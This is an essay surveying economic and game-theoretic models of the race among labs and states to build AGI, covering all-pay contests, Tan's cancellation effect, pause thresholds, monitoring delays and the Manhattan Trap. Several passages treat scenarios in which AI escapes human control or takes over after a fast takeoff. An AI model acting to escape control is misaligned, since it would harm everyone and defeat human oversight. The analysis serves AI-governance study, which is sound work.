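Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) asks which teams would choose to compete. It models the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays its own costs but only the winner gets a prize.

If a team spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the team's chance of building a dominant AGI is

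*a* × *x* ÷ (*b* + *x* + *y*)

where *a* is the best chance its technology allows and *b* is the difficulty of the research. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of spending costs *c*. Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams want the best possible chance of winning, as long as they don't expect to lose money. A team breaks even when

*x* + *y* = *a*/*c* − *b*

so it can afford to compete only until total spending reaches that limit.

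Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.05 for both teams, but *a* is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.3 for the weaker one. Their limits are then 6 and 4. If the stronger team spends 6, the weaker team would lose money however little it spent, so it stays out. The stronger team has a 30 percent chance of building AGI, and its expected winnings only just cover its costs.

If the stronger team wanted profit instead of victory, it would spend less, and the weaker team would enter. With the same numbers, the stronger team would spend 1.5 and the weaker team 2.5. A founder who is determined to control AGI may therefore deter more competitors than one who wants to get rich.

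Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of serious contenders would probably stay small, at around half a dozen, which was a good guess. They pointed to Amazon, IBM and Google, which dominated American patents in machine learning, but only Google is a front-runner in December 2026. Anthropic, another front-runner, didn't exist when they wrote. The heavy spending by labs that are months behind is also hard to explain with their model, unless those labs can still profit without catching up.

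They considered one way it could pay, through an intermediate prize for building something valuable that falls short of a dominant AGI. If this prize is worth 0.4 and each team's technology gives it a maximum chance of 0.5 of winning, the effect on spending is the same as raising *a* by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The stronger team's limit rises from 6 to 10, and its chance of building AGI from 30 to 33 percent.

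An intermediate prize therefore makes teams try harder, because a team improves its chance of winning one by spending more. The second prize in Lazear and Rosen's contest has the opposite effect, because the loser collects it however little effort it made. Most revenue from today's AI is an intermediate prize. A lab has to build a good coding agent before it can earn billions from one, and that work also brings it closer to AGI.

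Naudé and Dimitri expected an intermediate prize to improve the quality of the research, but thought making AGI more likely also made public control more urgent. Teams in their model don't choose a level of safety, so we can't use the model to determine whether the extra spending would go toward making AI safer or only toward building it sooner.

### What the models leave out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, though real labs can change theirs later. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, one reader suggested that a lab might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed their own work could soon be catastrophic. Learning about its own progress would then make a lab more careful, contrary to the model. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a front-runner will sometimes slow down after a scare. Over a long race,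 however, Armstrong and colleagues expect safety to fall bit by bit, as each team responds to its rivals' latest cut with another. In evolutionary models, companies copy whatever has worked for others, and such changes can build up over time.

The race models also have a single finish line. Another reader pointed out that having the best AI is useful long before anyone reaches superintelligence. A lab that loses one round can win the next, which should make labs less desperate in each round, but it also means the race never stops. When Anthropic and OpenAI released their best models about a week apart in November 2026, each had a reason to hurry even if neither expected AGI that month.

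Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A lab in second place could cause one too, perhaps while testing a system it never releases. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster. Being careful is less rewarding when a careless rival can cause the disaster anyway. If the two teams know nothing about their capabilities, each considers losing as bad as a disaster, and both teams' safety counts equally, each team chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, unless the race was already mild enough for full safety.

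Some safety work makes a product better. A company won't pay for a coding agent that deletes its files, and a bank won't use an assistant that reveals its clients' records. A careful lab could therefore win customers and use their money to go faster. This weakens the case for cutting corners, which is strongest if safety only slows a team down.

Suppose that, in the worked example with the 0.2 lead, the extra customers make up for half the speed that a team loses to safety. The weaker team would now have to cut its safety twice as far to gain the same ground, so it has less reason to try. The stronger team can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent.

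How much this helps depends on whether customers can see the danger. They can notice an agent that deletes files, but not a hidden fault that would matter only in a far more capable system. A lab that uses its newest model only for its own research, as it might at the start of a takeoff, has no customers for that model.

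## Why a danger to everyone may not stop the race

A sensible team may risk a catastrophe that would kill everyone, even though it couldn't then enjoy the prize for being first. Each team counts only its own losses, and holding back may not protect it if a rival goes ahead.

### What one person stands to lose

In an online discussion of AI arms races, one participant argued that nobody wants extinction, and nobody is better off if their own project causes it instead of someone else's. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that extinction is a far greater loss for society than for any one person. Economists put the value of a life at about $10 million, based on how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. A selfish person might therefore count extinction as a loss of $10 million. For all eight billion people alive, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations.

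If hurrying is worth $1 million to this person in pay and reputation, and they value their own life at $10 million, they would accept up to a 10 percent chance of extinction. For society, a benefit of $1 million wouldn't justify even a one-in-ten-billion chance. The $10 million figure is based on how people value much smaller risks, and few would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million. But even someone who valued their own life at a thousand times that amount would be ignoring nearly all of the harm.

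The other participant answered that a selfish individual was unlikely to build a competitive AI, and that although a large organization might, its members would care more about their own lives and their families' than about anything they hoped to gain. That isn't obvious if each life is valued at $10 million. If a lab has 5,000 employees with four close relatives each, the lives of employees and relatives together are worth $250 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation. Considering those lives as well as its share price would make such a lab only a little more careful than considering its share price alone.

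Dai also doubted that organizations act on what their members want. He asked how many people in a company with a million employees would have a say in when to launch an AGI. He added that governments had come close to nuclear war despite everything they had to lose. Even if large organizations did hold back, he argued, smaller ones would eventually be able to build AGI. His opponent expected governments to prevent that, and pointed out that small groups have done little damage with chemical and biological weapons because they lack the expertise. Lack of expertise is less of a barrier with AI, because anyone who copies a trained model gets much of the expertise with it.

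Dai expected AGI to come too early even if everyone eventually became careful enough. As research continues, the benefits of launching grow and the risk falls, until some lab decides launching is worthwhile. Suppose a lab would gain $200 billion by launching and would lose $1.65 trillion in a catastrophe, counting its business and its people. It would launch once the risk fell below 12 percent. If AGI were worth $100 trillion to the world, a little less than the world produces in a year, society should wait until the risk fell below about one in 800.

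This would be true even of a lab with no competitors. Rivalry gives a lab another reason to go early, which depends on what it expects its competitors to do.

### When caution depends on the rival

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a greater shared danger can change the kind of game two countries are playing. Take the earlier example, with 100 for first place, 40 for second and a 30 percent chance of winning for a careful country whose rival speeds up. If the shared cost rises from 10 to 15, a country's payoffs become:

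| | Rival stays careful | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays careful | 70 | 43 |
| Country speeds up | 67 | 55 |

Each country now does best by matching its rival, which makes this a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The change comes when the cost of the danger exceeds the expected gain from being the only one to accelerate:

(0.5 − 0.3) × (100 − 40) = 12

A country that doesn't know what its rival will do can use the same numbers to work out how much trust it needs. If the loss from the danger is *c*, being careful is the better choice when the chance that the rival is also careful is greater than 12 ÷ *c*. The country must be more than 80 percent sure of its rival if *c* is 15, 40 percent if *c* is 30, and 10 percent if *c* is 120. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, but it never rules out a race, because a country that is certain its rival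 will accelerate expects to lose *c* whether or not it is careful itself.

That would change if a second fast program added to the danger. If it added another 15, two racing countries would get 40 each, and a careful country facing a fast rival would get 43. Being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

In another version of the model, the countries can change their choices over time. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. Each could promise to be careful for as long as the other is, and to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can keep both countries careful if AGI is probably many rounds away and both earn more in the meantime by being careful than by racing. The threat is weaker if AGI is likely to arrive soon, because a country that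 cheats has less future cooperation to lose. It is also hard to know whether being careful would earn more, since racing brings better products sooner but accidents could drive customers away.

### Why a bigger catastrophe may not help

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by looking at a later moment, when the race is under way and either team could deploy an AGI. He assumes that a team can only deploy first or let its rival do so.

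Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, *D* what each team loses if it isn't, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Team deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Rival deploys first: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so going first is better by π*V* − *I*, which doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

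Suppose a safe AGI is worth 30, the chance that it is safe is 80 percent, and deploying it costs 8. The table shows what happens as the catastrophe gets worse.

| Loss if the AGI is unsafe | Team deploys first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of going first | AGI values at which a team deploys at an expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −20 | 16 | 10 to 35 |
| 200 | −24 | −40 | 16 | 10 to 60 |
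| 1,000 | −184 | −200 | 16 | 10 to 260 |

In every row, the team expects deploying its AGI to leave it worse off, but deploys anyway because it expects to do even worse if its rival deploys one. Tan calls the range in the last column the "suicide region". It starts at 10, where a safe AGI is worth just enough to cover the cost of deploying it, and ends where the team would expect to break even. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the break-even point without making the team any less willing to deploy.

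Tan contrasts this with the Cold War. A country that chose not to launch its nuclear weapons could expect to survive, as long as its enemy also held back for fear of retaliation. With the same numbers, holding back would be worth 0 instead of −20, so a first strike would make sense only if it were worth at least 35. That threshold would rise if war became more destructive.

The catastrophe no longer cancels out if a team thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, deploying first gains the team an extra 0.1 × 100, or 10, which Tan calls the saviour premium. That is more than the deployment cost of 8, so the team would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. If the loss were 1,000, the premium would be 100, so the more such a team fears a catastrophe,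 the stronger its reason to hurry. OpenAI's founders had a similar reason for wanting to beat Google.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs, for example through the liability and prize-sharing he recommends. He notes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction. That fits his model, but cheaper computing and fast-growing revenue could also explain the acceleration.

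### If the rival might wait

The cancellation effect depends mainly on the assumption that the rival will go ahead whenever the team doesn't. Tan says he treats the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat it as a choice.

Suppose instead that the rival might hold back, and that each team gets 0 if neither deploys. In the first row of the table, deploying is worth −4, while waiting is worth −20 times the chance that the rival deploys. The team should deploy only if it thinks that chance is above 20 percent. If the loss from ruin is 200, the chance has to be above 60 percent, and if it is 1,000, above 92 percent. So a bigger catastrophe gives a team more reason to wait, unless it is certain that its rival will deploy.

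Waiting can also make AGI safer. In Tan's formula, each extra year of safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If one year makes AGI 80 percent safe, two years make it 96 percent safe. When the loss from ruin is 200, a second year would turn the first team's expected loss of 24 into an expected gain of about 13. Both teams would be better off with that year, but neither can get it if the other won't wait.

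At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, they were describing a coordination game, in which each would pause if he could count on the others to pause too.

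### When two countries would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be before two rival states preferred a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). Each state chooses to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. Both states lose *C* if the AI escapes control.

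In this model, a state that races develops AGI faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AGI. The researchers chose 15 percent after reviewing surveys of AI experts, whose estimates vary widely. A state that pauses avoids this risk and can still win, so a "pause" here means slow, perfectly safe development.

The chance of winning follows the same kind of curve that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, where σ measures how much the result depends on luck. A state that races against an equally capable state that has paused wins 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 but only 68 percent when σ is 0.2, so a state gains less from racing when luck matters more.

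For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Luck (σ) | A state pauses if its rival does when *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above 8.9 times, each would pause no matter what the other did. In between, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would race if it expected the other to. Armstrong and colleagues, in their model of AI teams, treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. That assumption would make *C* zero here, too low for a pause in any row. People may therefore disagree about whether a moratorium is realistic largely because they disagree about how much worse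 a catastrophe would be than defeat.

A clear lead can remove the need for trust. Suppose one state would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and *W* and σ are as in the top row. If *C* was above about 1, the leader would pause no matter what its rival did, because it would probably win anyway. If *C* was above 3.7, the weaker state would pause in response. So at a *C* of 4, both would pause, although two equal states would still have to trust each other to pause. At a *C* of 2, the leader would pause and the weaker state would race to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion.

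They argue that states are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. These show growing concern, but not whether any government puts *C* above 1.6. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a real president may care more about the next election than about what happens in ten years.

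### Seeing a rival stop

Pausing is easier if a rival can see it and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from the most advanced firm's progress and ends once both have stopped.

Suppose a small step forward raises a firm's own profits by 1 percent, and the same step by its rival lowers them by half a percent. In the simplest version of the model, each firm keeps going until another step would carry a 1 percent chance of disaster. At that point a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped and could easily be beaten. Each firm knows this, so it can stop without fearing that the other will run ahead. If they could agree on a limit beforehand, they would stop when the risk per step reached half a percent. Competition therefore takes them further than they would like, but not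 all the way to disaster. Contrary to Tan's result, greater danger makes them stop sooner.

If a firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the firm falls behind while the rival is still creating danger. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing would lead to disaster after about a year on average, if we read their units of time as years. But in that example, two firms that trust each other to be rational would race forever only if it took more than 15 years, on average, to find out that a rival had stopped.

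Distrust makes stopping harder. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be an irrational type that never stops, whatever the danger. In the same example, if a firm takes two years on average to notice that the other has stopped, the firms always race to disaster when each gives the other less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, they might stop at once or might never stop. Above 17 percent, two rational firms become less likely to race forever as their trust grows.

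A partial improvement in monitoring could make it harder for firms to agree to stop. If each of two firms thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, they could agree to stop together when a stop takes three years to notice. When it takes one year they can't, because each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. When it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. The exact figures depend on an invented example.

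### Hidden capabilities

Labs can slow down without stopping forever. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In the model, there is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety research does.

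When the risk from racing is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. The danger depends on the most advanced AI, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, a team that holds back gains no safety, because its rival is ready to deploy at once.

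Faster safety research also makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less speed by matching its pace. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and pacing becomes possible once the rate of disaster from racing reaches 0.5. If safety research moved at 90 percent of top speed, a rate of 0.1 would be enough.

These results assume that each firm can see how advanced the other is. Labs keep their newest models private for months, which gives them time to cheat. Suppose a rival can't see a model until six months after a lab builds it, and that safety research moves at half of top speed. A lab that secretly worked at top speed would gain a lead equal to three months of top-speed work before its rival noticed, and could keep that lead even if the rival then started racing too. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore works only if the delay is short enough,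 though it can work with any delay if the danger is great enough.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their statements give each lab some reason to think the others might hold back. But a lab that planned to cheat would have reason to say the same, so inspections would be better evidence.

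### Racing a rival that has held back

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared what people would do with it. He changed course when he came to believe that Germany, whose scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, might build a bomb. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support American research. In its peak year, the project that followed cost 0.4 percent of the country's economic output.

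Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading scientist, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. This danger may have contributed a little to Germany's restraint, but the Americans had considered it too and went ahead. They tested their first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Szilard organized a petition, signed by 70 scientists, asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

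In Tan's terms, Szilard thought his rival was almost certain to go ahead, so holding back seemed to offer no protection. By mid-1942 that was no longer true, but nobody in the American project knew it. The project also helped create a real rival, since its stolen secrets sped up the Soviet bomb.

Daniel Ellsberg made a similar mistake over the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. He was an analyst at RAND, the research institute where two mathematicians had devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 and where Abraham and colleagues now work. In secret estimates, the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect a pension.

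When the 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four long-range missiles, Ellsberg concluded that the earlier count was not the only mistake. The Soviet Union had first tested such a missile in 1957 and could have built many more by 1961. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had not run a crash program during the only period when one might have let him disarm the United States.

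The Soviet Union later made the same kind of mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon gave up the American program in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

These cases don't show that fears of a rival are usually wrong, because people remember the striking mistakes. American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. After the Second World War, it expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the first Soviet test came after four years.

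## What a short window does to the incentive

In most models of the race, the winner gets its whole prize as soon as it has a working AGI. But if people lost control of AI a few months later, the winner would have little time to earn profits or use its influence, and it would never get lasting power. Whether racing would still be worthwhile depends on how much of the prize the winner could get before then.

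### When the winner collects each part

Acclaim begins the day a lab announces AGI, and shareholders can sell some of their stock years earlier. A later loss of control can't undo either. But cash is worth much less to someone with little time to use it. A founder who received $1 billion the day their lab won would have to spend about $11 million a day to use it all in three months, while one who sold the same shares four years earlier would already have had four years to use the money.

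The winner builds up profit and influence during the window. As long as its AI obeys it, the winner can sell the AI's work, and governments will want its advice. A three-month window would give the winner one quarter's profit.

Lasting power and fame come after the window, and only if someone is still in control. A founder who wants to shape the next century will not be able to if AI is in control by then.

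### Adding up the prize

The value of winning is then

*A* + *v*(1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r* + *qK*

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier sums. Here they stand for the following:

- *A* is what the winner collects at once.
- *v* is the value of a year of profit and influence.
- *T* is the length of the window in years.
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures impatience. At 0.05, a reward a year away counts for about 5 percent less than the same reward today.
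- *K* is the present value of everything that comes after the window if people keep control.
- *q* is the chance that they do.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let *A* be 10, *v* 20 a year, *r* 0.05 and *K* 500. A five-year window is worth about 4.4 years of income after discounting, or 88, and a three-month window is worth about 5. The whole prize is then:

| Chance of keeping control | Five-year window | Three-month window |
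|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 15 |
| 20% | 198 | 115 |

If there is no chance of control, shortening the window from five years to three months removes about 85 percent of the prize. If there is a 20 percent chance of control, it removes only 42 percent, because the chance of lasting power is worth 100 with either window.

The team also has to consider what it could lose. Suppose a catastrophe would cost its leader 200. The expected loss from racing is 200 × (1 − *q*) × *d*, where *d* is the chance that the team's own racing makes the difference between a catastrophe and none. If a rival would have built the same AI a month later, *d* is small. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that the team will win if it races and gain nothing if it doesn't. A short window can then have three different effects:

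| Effect of the short window | *q* | *d* | Expected loss | Five-year prize | Three-month prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops the race | 0 | 30% | 60 | 98 | 15 |
| It makes no difference | 20% | 50% | 80 | 198 | 115 |
| Racing pays even for three months, because a rival would go ahead anyway | 0 | 5% | 10 | 98 | 15 |

In the top row, the team would race for five years of profit but not for three months of it. In the middle row, it is mostly racing for lasting power, so the length of the window hardly matters. In the bottom row, the team expects a catastrophe whatever it does, so it might as well collect a small prize first. This is close to Tan's cancellation effect, in which a disaster that would happen either way doesn't affect the choice. If every team reasons like this, each is right that it can't prevent the catastrophe, but only because the others reason the same way.

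The middle row assumes that a team is as likely to keep control with three months as with five years, which is hard to believe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of control is 20 percent with a five-year window but only 5 percent with a three-month one. The three-month prize then falls to 40 and the expected loss rises to 95, so the short window stops this race too.

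But a fast takeoff also leaves the runner-up further behind, which could make lasting power worth more to the winner. If *K* rose from 500 to 2,000 for this reason, the three-month prize would be back at 115, and the team would race again. Because a fast takeoff makes control less likely but potentially more valuable, we can't tell from the formula alone whether it encourages or discourages racing overall.

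### The most confident teams

A short window would discourage some teams more than others if they disagree about the chance of control. With a three-month window and *d* at 30 percent (the top row of the table), racing is worthwhile for any team that puts this chance above about 8 percent.

Imagine ten labs that estimate their chances of controlling AGI at 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 10 percent. With a five-year window, all ten would race, since the prize exceeds the loss even with no chance of control. With a three-month window, only the two most confident would. Their average estimate is 9.5 percent, against 5.5 percent for all ten. If the average of the whole group is nearer the truth, the two labs still racing are the ones that have most overestimated their ability to control AGI.

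Fewer racers should mean less pressure to hurry, but it takes only one lab to start a takeoff.

### How fear of extinction makes people impatient

People discount the future partly because they might not live to see it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate the yearly risk of a person's own death, *m*, from the yearly risk of human extinction, *M*. A purely selfish person gives a reward next year a weight of (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), so the two risks count equally. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family of constant size, gives it a weight of 1 − *M*, ignoring their own death because their children will enjoy whatever they miss. Extinction would kill their descendants too, so even an unselfish person who comes to fear it should become more impatient.

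If *M* is 10 percent a year, there is a 35 percent chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit ten years from now. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it, unless people believe a particular remedy would work. That is a big exception, because few people would invest in a remedy they expected to fail. The argument therefore explains the neglect of slow or doubtful safety work better than it explains the neglect of a promising pause. Growiec and Prettner's result is also purely theoretical, and they don't test whether people who fear extinction behave this way.

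Suppose nobody knows when control will fail, but the risk is constant at *h* per year. Profit and influence are then worth *v*/(*r* + *h*), so the risk has the same effect as raising the discount rate *r* by *h*. If the window lasts five years on average, *h* is 0.2 and profit and influence are worth 80, compared with 88 if the window is certain to last five years.

People also differ in how impatient they are to begin with. Macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of about 5 percent a year. A meta-analysis that Growiec and Prettner cite found an average of about 33 percent in experiments on individuals, though estimates vary widely.

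Suppose that *K* represents 25 a year forever and the loss from catastrophe represents 10 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent these are worth 500 and 200, as before, but at 33 percent they are worth only 76 and 30. The three-month prize without control is still worth almost 15, because it arrives so soon. A patient leader would race for that prize only if *d* was below 7.5 percent, but an impatient one would race at a *d* of up to 49 percent. A short window therefore does little to deter people who don't care much about the later years.

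### People who expect to die soon

Someone with only a few years to live may also accept more danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

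Delaying the launch for a while is often best, because safety research reduces the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. If launching today carries a 50 percent risk, the best delay in Bostrom's formula is about nine years when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and about four years when it removes half. If research removes only a hundredth each year, waiting reduces the risk so slowly that it is better to launch at once.

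The best delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years, while someone with five years left should want to launch immediately.

In this model, impatience can make a person want superintelligence later or sooner. If superintelligence only makes life longer, an impatient person prefers to wait, because the extra centuries are too distant to justify a risk of dying now. If it also makes life much better, an impatient person may want it sooner, because waiting postpones the improvement.

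A cure for aging would probably reach the losers of the race too, so a longer life isn't necessarily part of the prize for being first. The chance of a longer life is a reason to want safe AGI soon, whoever builds it. A founder would count it as a reason to win only if they thought a rival would lose control of the AGI or withhold the cure. Bostrom mainly leaves aside the winner's own rewards, but he mentions "glory, profit, influence" in a footnote as reasons some people might have for hurrying.

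Nearly all of those 1,400 years would also come after the window. A founder who is sure control will fail can't hope for them, so a short window gives even an old or sick founder little reason to hurry unless they think control is possible. Some lab leaders may be making this calculation. In a reply to a reader of the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its writer suggested that lab chiefs "very well might be" considering life extension, but that most government leaders aren't.

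Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström took it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". The paper counts only the interests of people alive today, which makes the deaths caused by delay seem more important than the loss of all future generations. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one.

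A personal reason to hurry also doesn't determine what someone will do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer. He says he feels the urgency, yet he wrote the essay to argue for slowing down.

### People who collect before the finish

For some people, the short window after AGI matters less than the long period before it. Suppose AGI is five years away, the window will last three months, and nobody can keep control. Before AGI arrives, leading the race brings a chief executive money and status worth 10 units a year.

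At a 5 percent discount rate, those five years are worth 44 today. The three-month prize and the expected loss in the top row of the table are both five years away, so today's value of the prize is 12 rather than 15, and that of the loss is 47 rather than 60. The executive therefore gains by racing, even though the prize for finishing wouldn't justify it alone.

The executive would do better still by staying ahead for five years and stopping just before building AGI. But several executives could have the same plan, and whoever stopped first would give up the lead to the others. A lab that had promised its investors AGI would also have trouble explaining why it had stopped. And an executive could misjudge how close the lab was to AGI.

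### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it unwise. The paper responds to people who want the United States to beat China with a project like the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, it accepts two of their assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that countries are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival.

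The advantage would be decisive only if capability advanced too quickly for rivals to respond. But people are also least likely to keep control during such a rapid advance, because methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and there would be little time to invent new ones. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. In the window formula, a country that expects a very large *K* should also expect a short *T* and a low *q*.

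The same assumptions make war more likely. A nuclear power that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centers first. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons it might not attack, none of them reassuring. It might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The rival's project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or it might think it could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a country that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb the data centers.

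A country could also win the race and keep control of its AI but lose its own democracy, as the United States might after beating China. The few people in charge of a superintelligence that could dominate the world could also use it to dominate their own country. A race would make this more likely, because the project would have to be fast and secret, without public input.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think countries face a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only an example, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

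Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational country does build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

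### Replies to the trap

Some people who favor racing think no such agreement could last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a country that fell months behind might never catch up, so any country would be too tempted to break the agreement. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them. He argues that if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, building it is the same as using it, so the loser could not retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

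The essay answers Ash with a simple calculation. If winning is worth *W*, doom would be a loss of *D*, and nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence, then a country should hold back, provided its rival does, when the chance of doom is above

*W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

Ash's threshold of a 50 percent chance of doom is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A short window lowers the threshold further if it makes winning worth less.

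This is a good answer to Ash but not to Aschenbrenner, because the essay agrees that making sure nobody cheats is the hard part. A fast takeoff makes that harder, since inspectors who took three months to discover a secret project might find that it had already won the race or lost control of its AI. It might also be hard to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence projects to look different from ordinary commercial AI, partly because such projects would need the largest data centers. But today's labs are moving toward AGI by selling coding agents and chatbots, and they use the same data centers for these products and for their AGI work.

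Others doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. He also mentions North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt to make contact. This example is weaker, as he partly admits, because the industrial world has little to gain from the island and isn't trying to conquer it.

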